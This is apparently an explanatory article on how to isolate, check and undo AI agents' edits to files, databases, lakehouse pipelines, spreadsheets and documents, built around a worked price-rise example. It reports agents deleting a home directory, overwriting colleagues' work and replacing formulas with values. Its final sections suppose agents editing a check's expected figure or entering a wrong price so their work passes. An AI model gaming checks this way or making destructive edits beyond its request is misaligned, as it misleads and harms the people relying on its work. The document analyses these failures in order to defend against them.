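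Most turns change nothing that needs saving, but it is hard to tell which ones from the tool calls. In the recorded Terminal-Bench runs, 60% of calls ran a shell command, and a command such as `python script.py` could change a thousand files or none. Crab therefore monitors the operating system and, after each turn, checks whether any files, processes or memory have changed since the last checkpoint. It then saves nothing, only what changed, or everything. It holds back the model's next reply until the save is complete, so the agent can't move on before its state is saved.

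Crab skipped saving on 70% to 87% of turns, depending on the agent. Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found that it had missed no changes, though it sometimes saved files unnecessarily. Every crashed run recovered, and typical running times stayed within 1.9% of those for runs without a crash. A simpler rule is to save at fixed intervals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses every three turns as an example in the guide to its testing software. But saving at fixed intervals can mean saving a state that hasn't changed, and a crash just before the next save loses up to three turns of work.

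Agents might also use restore points to undo their own mistakes. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.6 spent 17 of its 52 steps cleaning up and lost about three minutes to a program that would not stop. Wu and colleagues estimate that a rollback command would have shortened the run from 434 seconds to 307. Rollback would probably be safer too, since an agent wiped a user's home directory while trying to remove a misplaced backup.

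Crab's recovery can repeat a command's effects outside the sandbox. If an agent runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during one of its commands, Crab restores the last checkpoint and issues the command again. Restoring the checkpoint removes any local changes from the first attempt, so repeating them does no harm. But if the command had already emailed a quote to a customer, the customer would receive it twice.

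None of these restore points cover a database on another machine either. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the files, the report no longer matches the database.

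## How can changes to databases and data pipelines be isolated and undone?

A database can treat the whole price rise as one transaction, so a crash at row 600 would leave all 1,000 prices as they were. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the agent could send these commands:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO price_history SELECT id, price FROM products;
SAVEPOINT before_rise;
UPDATE products SET price = ROUND(price * 1.03, 2)
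  WHERE currency = 'USD';                             -- reply: UPDATE 940
ROLLBACK TO before_rise;
UPDATE products SET price = ROUND(price * 1.03, 2);   -- reply: UPDATE 1000
COMMIT;
```

After copying the old prices into a history table, the agent sets a savepoint, which PostgreSQL's *SAVEPOINT* page describes as a mark inside a transaction. The agent can later undo everything it did after the mark. The first update mistakenly covers only products priced in dollars, so it misses 60 products with no currency entered. PostgreSQL reports 940 changed rows instead of the expected 1,000. Going back to the savepoint keeps the history copy but undoes the 940 changes, so the second attempt doesn't raise those prices twice. If the second count were wrong too, a plain `ROLLBACK` would undo the whole transaction.

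Having the script check the count is safer than having the agent read it and decide. The script should also compare the new total with $51,500, because a 30% rise would also change 1,000 rows.

### When the agent stops to think

A database can run all of these commands in well under a second, but problems arise when an agent sends them one at a time and spends minutes reasoning between them.

PostgreSQL locks each row that a transaction changes and, as PostgresAI's *How to deal with long-running transactions (OLTP)* explains, releases the locks only when the transaction ends. Suppose the agent raises the prices, then spends four minutes on the quote workbook before committing. Colleagues can still read the old prices, but anyone who tries to change one has to wait, by default indefinitely, so PostgreSQL's manual calls it "a bad idea" to hold transactions open for long periods. An open transaction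 also stops the database from clearing out old versions of rows, so tables grow. With the setting described on postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* page, an administrator can have PostgreSQL end any session that sits idle inside a transaction for too long. The limit is off by default, and if it were set to one minute, an agent that spent two minutes thinking in the middle of a transaction would lose the whole transaction.

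Long pauses also make the agent's information go stale. By default, PostgreSQL lets each query see changes others committed before it began. The agent might read a total of $50,000, and while it is thinking, a colleague might take $5 off product 812. The total after the rise would then be about $51,494.85, which is just outside the $5 allowance, so the check would fail even though nobody made a mistake.

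Under stricter settings, the agent sees the data as it was when its transaction started. Its update fails if someone else has since changed one of the rows. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the application should then retry the whole transaction from the beginning, which takes a conventional program a few milliseconds. But suppose an agent reads all the prices, thinks for 20 minutes and then updates them, while colleagues change a price at random moments, every 15 minutes on average. Only about one attempt in four would succeed. If the transaction took one second, about one attempt in 900 would fail.

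An agent should therefore read and think before opening a transaction, then submit one short script that checks the row versions, makes the changes and commits.

Even in a short script, changing a table's structure can prevent earlier edits from being rolled back. MySQL commits any open transaction before it runs `ALTER TABLE`, `CREATE INDEX`, `TRUNCATE TABLE` and several dozen other statements, and MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes the same behaviour. Suppose the agent raises the prices, adds a column for the old ones, finds an error and sends `ROLLBACK`. MySQL accepts the command, but the prices stay raised because adding the column committed them. If the agent assumes the rollback worked and tries again, the prices go up a second time. MySQL also commits an open transaction when the agent starts a new one inside it. PostgreSQL can roll back most structural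 changes, but not its automatic counters, so an abandoned run may leave a gap in the quote numbers.

### Going back in time

`ROLLBACK` cannot undo a transaction after it commits. The usual remedy is point-in-time recovery, which restores a full backup and replays the database's log up to a chosen moment. On an ordinary PostgreSQL server, this works only for all the server's databases together, according to PostgreSQL's manual, so it cannot revert one table and leave the rest unchanged.

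Suppose the agent commits a mistaken 30% price rise at 9:00 and someone notices at 11:00. By then, 40 customers have placed orders and a colleague has corrected a dozen addresses. Restoring the database to its 8:59 state brings back the right prices but removes the orders and the corrections.

*Instant restore* describes a restore in Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, as "Overwrite, not a merge", and the restore affects every database on the branch. It takes a few seconds and keeps the state from just before it in a backup branch, so the 40 orders would still exist there, but someone would have to copy them back. A restore doesn't change files in Neon's object storage, so a quote workbook stored there would still show the 30% rise.

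Other services restore into a separate copy. Amazon's RDS creates a new database and leaves the original unchanged, and Databricks' *Point-in-time restore* describes a similar approach. The company can then copy only the old prices back to the live table, skipping any product whose price has changed again since 9:00. This keeps the orders, but the customers who paid too much still need refunds.

A database can be restored only as far back as the provider keeps the log. Neon keeps six hours by default on its free plan and one day on paid plans, which can extend this to 30 days. Amazon allows up to 35 days. With the one-day default, a mistake the agent makes on Friday evening can no longer be undone by Monday morning.

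### Working on a branch of the database

Neon can also create a branch, which acts as a separate copy of the live database, before the agent starts. The agent can then change prices, add columns and think for an hour without locking anything that colleagues use. *BranchBench* (2026), a test of databases that support branches, explains how this works without copying the data. Neon sends the database's log to separate servers, which rebuild each part of the database from the log on request. A new branch starts at a point in that log and adds its own entries from there.

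The difficult part is getting the changes back into the live database. Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* states that Neon cannot automatically merge branches after they diverge. Neon recommends testing changes to a table's structure on the branch, then running the same migration script on the live database. It also suggests several ways to copy data across, including one that overwrites existing rows. A company could instead pause all changes and switch its application to the branch, but that would discard any changes others had made to the live database since the branch was created. If the branch is only out of date, Neon's *Reset from parent* will refresh it, but that deletes the agent's work there and leaves no backup.

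Dolt, a database modelled on Git, can merge branches using a three-way merge like the file merge in the previous section. It stores each table as a tree of small pieces and identifies each piece by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Two branches share every piece that neither has changed, and Dolt can find differences quickly because equal hashes mean equal contents. Ang and colleagues credit only Dolt, among the production systems they compared, with full support for both comparing and merging. MatrixOne, another database, can merge single tables. According to its *Branch Management Guide*, the user chooses whether to skip conflicting rows or accept the branch's values.

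Merging data is hard when the same value has changed on both the branch and the live database. For example, the agent might raise the price of product 812 from $80.00 to $82.40 on a branch while a colleague cuts the live price to $75.00.

| How the change returns to the live table | Price of product 812 |
|---|---|
| Copy the branch's rows over the live ones (Neon) | $82.40, and the colleague's cut is lost |
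| Three-way merge (Dolt) | A conflict between $82.40 and $75.00 for someone to settle |
| Merge that skips conflicts (MatrixOne) | $75.00, without the increase |
| Merge that accepts the branch's values (MatrixOne) | $82.40, and the colleague's cut is lost |
| Run the tested update again on the live table | $77.25 |

Only the last method gives the right price, $77.25, because neither branch contains it. If someone added a product after the agent created its branch, this method would also raise that product's price, while the other methods would miss it. The row count would then be 1,001, and someone would have to decide whether the new product should have been included.

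Rerunning the update works because the agent's change follows a rule. If the agent had corrected 300 misspelt addresses by reading each one, there would be no rule to rerun, and merging would work better because colleagues would probably have edited few of the same addresses.

A database branch can stop matching the state of a running program, just as restored files can. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes the opposite problem. If only the agent's Python program branches, both copies write to the same database, and each copy's experimental changes are visible to the other.

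### Many branches at once

Some agents try several solutions and keep the best. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, call this agentic speculation and argue that databases need redesigning for it. In their example, an agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight might test many assignments, each with dozens of updates, before it shows one to a person. They found that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and rolled back 50 times more often.

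Liu and colleagues also measured how agents query databases. On BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into SQL, extra attempts raised the success rate by 14% to 70%. When GPT-4o-mini attempted each question 50 times, often less than 10–20% of the steps in the resulting query plans were distinct, so a database could run the repeated steps just once. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 had to combine data from two databases. Telling it where to find relevant information cut its average from 12.67 to 10.38 queries per attempt.

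For updates, they propose multi-world isolation. The database would keep thousands of nearly identical branches logically separate, store their common data once, and discard all but one branch almost instantly. This is a research agenda, and their experiments tested only reading. Their case for branched updates relies mostly on the figures from Neon. The models they tested are now old, and stronger ones may need fewer attempts.

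Ang and colleagues tested whether existing databases could support this kind of work. They simulated five jobs, including software development, data cleaning and a supply-chain forecast with 1,000 separate trials, and gave each system two hours per job. No system completed all five. Dolt completed three but failed the forecast, as did Neon. Ordinary PostgreSQL transactions completed the forecast but only one other job, because a transaction can't keep several alternatives open for comparison.

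Creating a branch took 25 times longer in Neon than in Dolt, and switching branches took 1,500 times longer, partly because Neon starts a new computing server for every branch and partly because the tests used its hosted service, which added network delays. Dolt's reads, however, became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Either database would do for the price rise, which needs only one branch, but the differences in speed would matter for an agent that opens a branch at every step.

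### Pipelines that write several tables

Many companies keep their analytical data in a lakehouse rather than a single database. A lakehouse stores tables as files in cloud storage and lets many separate programs work on them. A data pipeline is a chain of these programs, each of which reads one or more tables and writes another. Apache Iceberg, a common format for such tables, can replace one table atomically, but a pipeline usually writes several.

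*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three tables: a parent, a child computed from the parent, and a grandchild computed from the child. In the price job, these might be the product prices, the lines of each quote, and the total for each customer. The first run updates all three. The second run updates the parent and then crashes, leaving one new table and two old ones. Each table is valid on its own, so Iceberg detects no error. A sales report that reads all three would combine the new prices with totals based on the old ones.

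*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) explains why database transactions don't transfer easily to lakehouses. A database controls both the data and the programs that change it. In a lakehouse, the first step of a pipeline might be written in SQL and the next two in different versions of Python, each running on its own machine. Bauplan, a lakehouse that both papers describe, combines three mechanisms to deal with this.

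In Bauplan, every step has a **table contract** that declares its output columns, their types and whether they may contain blanks. Without a contract, a quantity column can change from whole numbers to decimals, and a SQL step that adds up the quantities will still run, but the next step, which expects whole numbers, will break. Bauplan checks contracts at three points to catch each error as early as possible. The programmer's editor can catch a mismatch while a person or an agent writes the code. Before a run, Bauplan checks that each step's output fits the next step's input. During the run, it checks the actual data before saving it. Contracts describe the form of the data, so they don't flag a price that has risen by 30% but is still a decimal number.

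Each time a step writes a table, Bauplan records a commit that lists the current version of every table. Branches point to these commits, as in Git. Creating a branch copies no data, and merging one only changes which files the tables point to. Bauplan also records the code and starting commit of every run, so someone can later repeat a failed run on the same data.

**Transactional runs.** Bauplan never writes a pipeline's output directly to the branch that people use, which is normally called main. Instead, it follows four steps:

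1. It creates a temporary branch from main.
2. It runs the pipeline and writes all the tables to the temporary branch.
3. It runs the user's tests on that branch.
4. If everything has passed, it merges the temporary branch into main and deletes it. Otherwise main stays as it was, and the temporary branch remains for someone to inspect.

In the three-table example, the second run would crash on its temporary branch, and the sales report would keep using the three old tables, which match each other. Bauplan also cuts each step off from the public internet, so a pipeline can't email a quote from a branch that later fails.

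The tests in step 3 cover only the temporary branch. If someone else changes main during the run and a three-way merge combines the two, the merged tables are untested. Sheng and colleagues also accept that the extra steps suit large, infrequent jobs better than a stream of small updates. They report that people and coding assistants have created millions of branches on Bauplan. This shows that the branches work at scale, but it doesn't measure how often a bad result reaches main.

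### A failed branch that others can use

To check whether a branch behaves like a transaction, Sheng and colleagues wrote a simplified model of Bauplan's commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a tool that automatically searches small cases for violations of a specification. They assumed that Iceberg's guarantees for single tables hold.

Alloy found a sequence of permitted steps that recreates the original problem. A user's run fails after writing the parent table, and its temporary branch stays open. An agent creates its own branch from that one, does some other work and merges the result into main. Main now contains the new parent table with the old child and grandchild tables, although the failed run never merged anything.

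Databases such as PostgreSQL avoid this because nobody else can see the changes of an aborted transaction. Bauplan could hide failed branches too, but Sheng and colleagues are reluctant to do so because the completed work can be useful. If only the child step was faulty, someone could fix its code and continue from the parent table that the failed run had already computed. The researchers have not yet settled on a rule. One compromise would be to let anyone read a failed branch but block merges from its descendants until a complete run has rebuilt all three tables.

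The choice matters for the repair agents that Tagliabue and colleagues describe, which fix a pipeline on a branch after a run fails. The platform then runs a verifier, which is a test an engineer wrote in advance, and a person approves the merge. The agent has good reason to start from the failed branch, since part of the work is already there. The verifier would catch the mixture only if the engineer had written it to check that all three tables came from the same run.

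## How can edits to spreadsheets and documents be kept to what was asked?

After raising the prices in the database, the agent has to update the quote workbook. Suppose the workbook has a Prices sheet with 1,000 typed prices and a Quote sheet for a customer who wants 10 units of product 812 at $80.00 each and 25 units of another product at $40.00 each. Formulas on the Quote sheet look up the prices, multiply them by the quantities, add up the lines and subtract a 5% discount. The total is $1,710.00 before the price rise and should be $1,761.30 after it.

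The agent only needs to replace the 1,000 prices, and the formulas will recalculate the values that depend on them. But in an ordinary workbook, the agent can also change anything else in the file.

### Why workbooks are easy to damage

A cell with a formula stores both the formula and its last result, the cached value. A script that edits the file without Excel can change a price and leave the old total in place, or save the formula with no result. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a run in which an agent tried to keep both formulas and cached values by editing the XML inside the workbook file. The first attempt was fragile, and the agent had to repair some of the cells.

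A cell can also show the right number when its formula is missing. If the agent types $1,761.30 over the formula for the total, the quote looks correct. But if the customer then asks for 12 of product 812, the total stays at $1,761.30 when it should be $1,917.86. *MBABench* (2026), which tests agents on finance spreadsheets, points out that checking only the values can't detect this.

People often work in the same workbook at the same time, and some changes make sense only together. In a test task from *AuthorityLens* (2026), an agent has to change two cells from 10 and 0 to 7 and 3 in a single batch. If it updated them one after the other, a colleague might briefly see a total of 7 or 13 instead of 10.

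### Undo and version history

Undo steps back through one person's recent actions. Version History keeps earlier copies of the whole workbook, so restoring one also removes whatever colleagues have added since.

Several spreadsheet agents are add-ins, which are programs that run inside Excel, and undo is less dependable for their edits. Before September 2025, any edit by an add-in not made by Microsoft cleared the user's undo history, according to Microsoft's *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (2025). Users can now undo most of these edits, and a developer can group several so that one Ctrl+Z reverses them all. A group lasts 20 seconds by default and 120 seconds at most, which is short for an agent that pauses between edits to process its next step.

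Some actions still clear the undo history. Microsoft's list includes saving the workbook, copying or deleting a sheet, and refreshing all data connections. If an add-in changes the prices and then refreshes all the connections, the user can no longer undo the price changes.

Excel's Show Changes pane can also list who changed which cells. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the pane covers values and formulas but leaves out formatting, charts and hidden cells. It sometimes lacks the old value when a script or add-in made the edit, so someone checking an agent's edits made that way may not see what was replaced.

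### What spreadsheet assistants offer

The table below draws on Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, along with related help pages.

| Assistant | Before an edit | Ways to go back | Ways to see what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel | A plan, if the user chooses plan mode | Undo or Version History | Highlighted cells, Show Changes, or a summary on request |
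| Gemini in Sheets | A plan to review | A button that reverses the last action | The code behind a result, in some cases |
| Claude for Excel | A warning before it overwrites data, and confirmation of risky operations | A trusted copy from before the edit | An optional log sheet |
| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | A plan on request, with the sheets and ranges it will change | A duplicate from before the edit | A list of changes on request |

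Copilot edits the live workbook by default, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, and anyone who shares the file can see the changes after a save. Copilot highlights the cells it changes, but Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) explains that the highlights disappear when Copilot's turn ends. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning off AutoSave before experimenting. Since August 2026, Copilot can also help undo particular edits, according to *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026).

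An agent's plan may not match the edits it then makes. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with and without a prototype of Copilot's plan mode. People preferred working with a plan and asked for fewer corrections when they had one, but the finished workbooks were not notably different. The tasks were open-ended, so a plan might help more when the user wants one narrow change to an existing file.

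In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues had 16 people use an agent that pauses after each step and shows the formula and the cells it affects. The participants caught errors that the researchers believed they would have missed in a finished workbook. Pausing at every step takes the user's time, though, and approving 1,000 prices one by one would be tedious.

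A list of changes that the agent writes itself is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of what it did, so it will probably omit accidental changes.

### How often the edits go wrong

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 financial-modelling tasks, which average 15 sheets and 1,165 cells to change. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, got 90% of those cells right on average but only 34 of the 100 workbooks entirely right. When it had to find and fix errors that nobody had pointed out, it got only 12 of 100 workbooks right. In one failure, it wrote textbook formulas for figures such as book value per share but pointed them to the wrong rows, and only 4% of the cells came out right.

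Newer models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date. But even a low error rate matters in large workbooks. If mistakes occurred at random, an agent that got 99.9% of cells right would complete only about 31% of 1,165-cell jobs without a mistake.

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, looked more closely at damage outside the request by giving 170 editing tasks to three products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change, but only 42 of its files passed all the checks. In the other eight, all workbooks, a hidden sheet called Lists had become visible. That may be harmless, but if a company keeps its profit margins on such a sheet, emailing the workbook to a customer could reveal them.

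The three products passed between 50% and 63% of the 70 medium tasks. In one of WorkBuddy's failures, the displayed average was correct but no longer updated when the source data changed, apparently because WorkBuddy had replaced the formula with a number. None of the products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which each required matching changes to a workbook, a presentation and a document.

The zero is a harsh score because one failed check fails the whole task, and some of the checks are questionable. For example, a chart value failed one medium-task check because it was more precise than the reference answer. No independent reviewers have compared the verdicts with human judgement. Still, Codex averaged only 44 out of 100 for the requested changes on the hard tasks, so strict rules about the rest of the file can't explain the result.

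### Refreshing the quote on a copy

A safer method is to let the agent work on a copy and have ordinary software check the result:

1. Make two copies of the workbook and note the original's version number.
2. Let the agent edit one copy and leave the other alone.
3. Recalculate both copies in Excel and save them.
4. Compare them cell by cell, once for formulas and typed entries and once for displayed values. Compare formatting, charts and hidden sheets too.
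5. Test the totals against figures from outside the workbook.
6. Replace the original only if its version number is still the same.

Existing agent instructions include parts of this. Those in *Skill Transfer* (2026) require the agent to recalculate, reopen the saved file, read the values back, and deliver the workbook only after every check passes. *DUET* (2026) counts a change outside the request as a defect even if the requested change is correct. An agent can ignore or misread such instructions, so the surrounding software should run the comparison.

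Recalculating both copies prevents false alarms. If the quote shows today's date, for example, the date will change in both copies and the comparison won't blame the agent for it. For the price rise, the two comparisons should give these results:

| Cells | Formula or typed entry | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 prices | New prices | Up 3%, to the nearest cent |
| Prices and line amounts on the Quote sheet | No change | Up 3%, to the nearest cent |
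| Quote total | No change | From $1,710.00 to $1,761.30 |
| Quantities, discount and everything else | No change | No change |

If the agent types the total over its formula, the displayed value matches the table but the formula is gone. The total can also stay at $1,710.00 even though every formula is unchanged, as it should be, if the Quote sheet takes its prices from an old price list elsewhere in the file.

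Comparing cells by position doesn't work if the agent inserts a row, because every cell below it moves and appears to have changed. The software should match rows by product number instead.

For step 5, the prices should pass the same $51,500 test as the database table. The software can also change a quantity on a spare copy to check that the formulas still work. Ordering 12 of product 812 should bring the total to $1,917.86.

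Step 6 prevents a lost update. If a colleague changes the quantity of product 812 in the original from 10 to 12 while the agent is working, the replacement fails and the agent has to start again from a fresh copy. The storage service should check the version and replace the file in a single request, since otherwise someone could save a change between the check and the replacement.

In a busy workbook, the agent might never get a chance to make its edit. The software could instead write only the 1,000 tested prices into the current workbook. The workbook's formulas would then calculate the total from the new prices and the colleague's quantity, giving $1,917.86. Copying the total from the test would give the wrong quote. Writing only the prices also avoids clearing the Show Changes pane, which can happen when the whole file is replaced.

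### An edit contract for documents

Lost updates happen in documents too. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a whole paper with a new title and overwrites a co-author's latest revision. The request looks complete, and the paper still compiles.

RevGuard ties each edit to a contract with six parts: the version the agent started from, the files it reads, the files it writes, the full set of allowed files, a limit on changed lines, and passages that must survive word for word. For one request to change a title, the contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels. An edit then goes through four stages:

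1. **Contract.** One model drafts the contract from the user's request, and a second model reviews it. Ordinary code then tidies the contract, checks that the protected passages really occur in the document, and installs it.
2. **Staging.** The agent makes its edit without touching the shared document. It can't loosen the contract while it has changes staged.
3. **Preview.** Code checks the staged edit against the contract and computes an identifier from the starting version, the contract and the staged text.
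4. **Commit.** RevGuard commits only if the identifier still matches and the shared document hasn't changed. Otherwise the agent has to update its edit and preview it again, or give up.

The identifier closes a loophole in ordinary approval. Without it, an agent could get approval for a two-line change and then commit something else.

### What the contracts caught

Chen and colleagues tested RevGuard on papers and templates written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They planted faults by altering the staged text or the shared document between the edit and the commit. The main test had 144 runs, covering 12 tasks, two editing models and three kinds of contract. The agent completed the requested edit in 136 runs, and none of the planted faults reached the final document.

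In three of the eight failures, GPT-5 mini wrote a malformed citation command that compiled anyway. In two others, the drafting model had protected the old title that the user wanted to replace. Runs with contracts written by the task designers succeeded 44 times out of 48, compared with 46 for the models' contracts. In one of those runs, the agent noticed a planted fault and safely abandoned its edit, leaving the job undone.

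A larger test compared five methods on 30 new tasks, with three editing models and two attempts at each. At a reviewer's request, Chen and colleagues ran the same tasks with Git's three-way merge.

| Method | Successful runs | Planted faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Unguarded patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the existing content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
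| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git merged cleanly in 176 of its 180 runs. In the 36 runs that tested only simultaneous editing, it kept both people's work every time, so it's a good defence against lost updates. It succeeded in only 17 of the other 144. Git doesn't check edits against the user's request, so when the user asked only for a new title, it also accepted the deletion of a citation.

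The comparison favours contracts, because the planted faults broke the kinds of rule that contracts contain. The 132 faults also don't show how often agents make such mistakes on their own. For the unguarded patches, successes and committed faults add up to 178 of the 180 runs, so nearly all the failures probably came from planted faults.

In the main test, the second model's review brought seven of 48 contracts closer to what the task required without weakening their protection, but the success rate stayed the same. In the larger test, the reviewed contracts had ten fewer successes. Most of the safety seems to come from the ordinary code that enforces the contract.

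### How far the results reach

The larger test was formally inconclusive because Chen and colleagues had required in advance that every run with a reviewed contract install a valid one, and one run didn't. In that run, the reviewing model twice specified a passage for RevGuard to protect that didn't appear in the document in that form, so RevGuard did not start the edit. A repaired version installed valid contracts in all 48 of its runs, but the original error never recurred, so the repair was not tested against it.

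The editing models were small (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and every task was a short edit to a LaTeX file. The main test used only two sets of documents. A stronger model might write better contracts, but a long rewrite would be harder to describe in a contract.

RevGuard also doesn't test whether the new text is correct. In a run with the repaired version, the agent was supposed to change a heading that read "What is Deep Learning?" but changed the same words in a hidden comment instead. The edit touched two lines in an allowed file and removed nothing protected, so RevGuard accepted it.

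A contract doesn't detect when an edit leaves out a necessary change, either. One of Wu and Wu's tasks changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time elsewhere in the document. A contract with a tight limit on changed lines would have allowed this incomplete edit and might have blocked the full correction.

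The same approach could work for the quote workbook if the contract listed cells instead of files and limited the number of changed cells instead of changed lines. The contract would protect every formula on the Quote sheet and let the agent write to the 1,000 price cells. It would have to allow the displayed total to change, since changing it is the purpose of the job. To catch a wrong percentage, it would also need the expected total.

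## Which checks can stop a bad edit before it is committed?

To catch a mistake like the misplaced heading that RevGuard accepted, a check must use more information than a list of allowed files. The table below orders eight checks by how much information they use, from the file alone to everything a person knows about the company and its customers.

| Check | An error it catches in the price job | An error it misses |
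|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A workbook that Excel can't open | A price of $824.00 instead of $82.40 |
| Schema and types | "82.40 USD" stored as text in a column of numbers | A price in euros in a column of dollars |
| Keys and references | A quote line for a product that doesn't exist | A quote line for the wrong product |
| Totals | 400 products that still have their old prices | Two products with each other's prices |
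| Nothing else changed | A customer discount that the agent "tidied" | A wrong price in a cell the agent was allowed to change |
| Tests or a build | A quote total that stays the same when a quantity changes | A mistake in a case nobody wrote a test for |
| A second model's judgement | A cover letter that announces a 3% price cut | A breach of a company rule that nobody wrote down |
| A person reading the difference | A higher price for a customer with a fixed-price contract | One wrong price among 1,000 |

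Bauplan's table contracts belong in the second row, and RevGuard's edit contracts mostly in the fifth. Ordinary code can run the first six checks, usually in seconds and with the same result every time, so it makes sense to run them before paying for a model to review the edit or asking a person to do so.

### What a total can reveal

The simplest check on the price rise is to count the rows. If the table had 1,000 products before the run and 990 after, the agent deleted some. But the count is the same whether prices rise by 3%, by 30% or not at all.

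The $5 allowance on the $51,500 total covers half a cent of rounding on each of the 1,000 rows. Rounding errors usually cancel out and leave a difference of a few cents, but the total can be off by the full $5 even when every edit is correct. If every old price ended in 50 cents, every new price would round up by half a cent and the total would be $51,505.

The two checks together still let some errors through. These totals ignore rounding:

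| What the agent did | Rows | Total | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a $4.00 product and raised the rest | 999 | $51,495.88 | Row count |
| Missed the last 400 products | 1,000 | $50,900.00 | Total |
| Raised every price by 30% | 1,000 | $65,000.00 | Total |
| Made one price $4 too high | 1,000 | $51,504.00 | Neither |
| Swapped the new prices of two products | 1,000 | $51,500.00 | Neither |
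| Skipped products worth $5,000 and raised others worth $5,000 twice | 1,000 | $51,504.50 | Neither |

A row-by-row rule catches all six. If the history table holds the old prices from just before this run, one query lists every product whose new price is wrong or missing:

```sql
SELECT id FROM price_history h LEFT JOIN products p USING (id)
WHERE p.price IS DISTINCT FROM ROUND(h.price * 1.03, 2);
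```

However, the query contains the same formula as the update, so anyone who can write the query could also write the update and run it without an agent. The query also repeats any misunderstanding of the request. If the manager wanted to raise only the prices of imported goods, the update and the query would both be wrong.

A looser rule takes less thought to write. If every price should rise by 3%, the rule might be that no price may fall at all or rise by more than 5%. This catches a swap that leaves an $80.00 product at $41.20. It also catches a new price that is $4 too high on that product, because the total rise would be 8%. It misses the same error on a $400 product, where the total rise would be only 4%. Loose rules are more useful for work that no formula can do, such as correcting 300 misspelt addresses. Code can still check that every corrected postcode exists and belongs to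 the right town.

### A small checker for an untrusted agent

An agent doesn't have to be reliable if a reliable program checks its work. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this idea to run unknown programs safely inside the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. The kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier or any outside authority. Checking the proof is easy even when finding it is hard.

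Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, applied the idea to repairing data pipelines on Bauplan. Their prototype starts with a pipeline that crashes because two software packages have incompatible versions.

1. The agent reads the logs of the failed run and queries the tables to find the cause.
2. It changes the package versions in the pipeline's code and runs the pipeline again on a separate branch of the data.
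3. When the agent has finished, a verifier that the data's owner wrote examines the branch and returns true or false. It runs outside the agent's loop.
4. If the answer is true, the branch can merge into main.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through the repair in a sample run. GPT-5 mini failed, but didn't damage the live tables. Tagliabue and Greco tested one simulated fault and present the prototype as a demonstration, so their results don't show how often agents succeed or how often a verifier would let a bad repair through.

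A proof that a program obeys a policy covers every run, whatever the input, but the agent in this design doesn't supply one. The verifier examines only the tables from one run. Tagliabue and Greco say its conditions are less about formal properties than about what the business needs from the tables. For the price job, the verifier might require 1,000 rows and a total within $5 of $51,500. It would then merge a branch with two swapped prices, because the swap changes neither the row count nor the total. Necula and Lee's method would rule out anything the policy forbids, but nobody has a formal policy that specifies the prices the sales manager had in mind.

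Tagliabue and Greco argue that agents are no more able than people to push silent bugs into live data. This is true only if the verifier checks agents' changes as thoroughly as reviewers check people's changes.

### Who writes the checks

An agent that writes its own test can repeat the same misreading of the request in both the edit and the test. If it wrongly thinks the user asked for 30%, it will test for a total of $65,000, and the edit will pass. Someone else should therefore write the important checks from the request before the agent starts.

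That person also has to know the business. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on five short functions, each with a planted bug that broke an industry convention. One function called for aircraft maintenance only when flying hours and flight cycles had both passed their limits, though either should have been enough. The reviewers caught some of the bugs in every run and others in none. Another function estimated interest rates with the wrong formula, and one model declared the formula correct in all five of its reviews while complaining about something else. A reviewer can hardly enforce a convention it has never seen written down, though five functions are too few to show how often AI reviewers miss such bugs in general.

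The agent shouldn't be able to change the checks. If it could, an agent whose total is stuck at $50,900 might edit the expected total to match. The agent should still be able to report that a check looks wrong, because a correct total can fail if a colleague cuts a price just before the run.

The owner could avoid this by telling the software to multiply the current total by 1.03 instead of using a fixed figure. But then the check would also accept the rerun after the crash at row 600, because that run ends exactly 3% above where it started, even though the prices of 600 products have gone up twice. The fixed figure catches the double rise. Running both checks and asking a person when they disagree would cover both cases.

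### When a check rejects correct work

The 5% limit on price rises can reject a correct run. If the company sells a 17-cent washer, a 3% rise rounds its price up to 18 cents, which is an increase of 5.9%. An agent might then replace the correct price with a wrong one to pass the check. People may also switch off a check that raises many false alarms.

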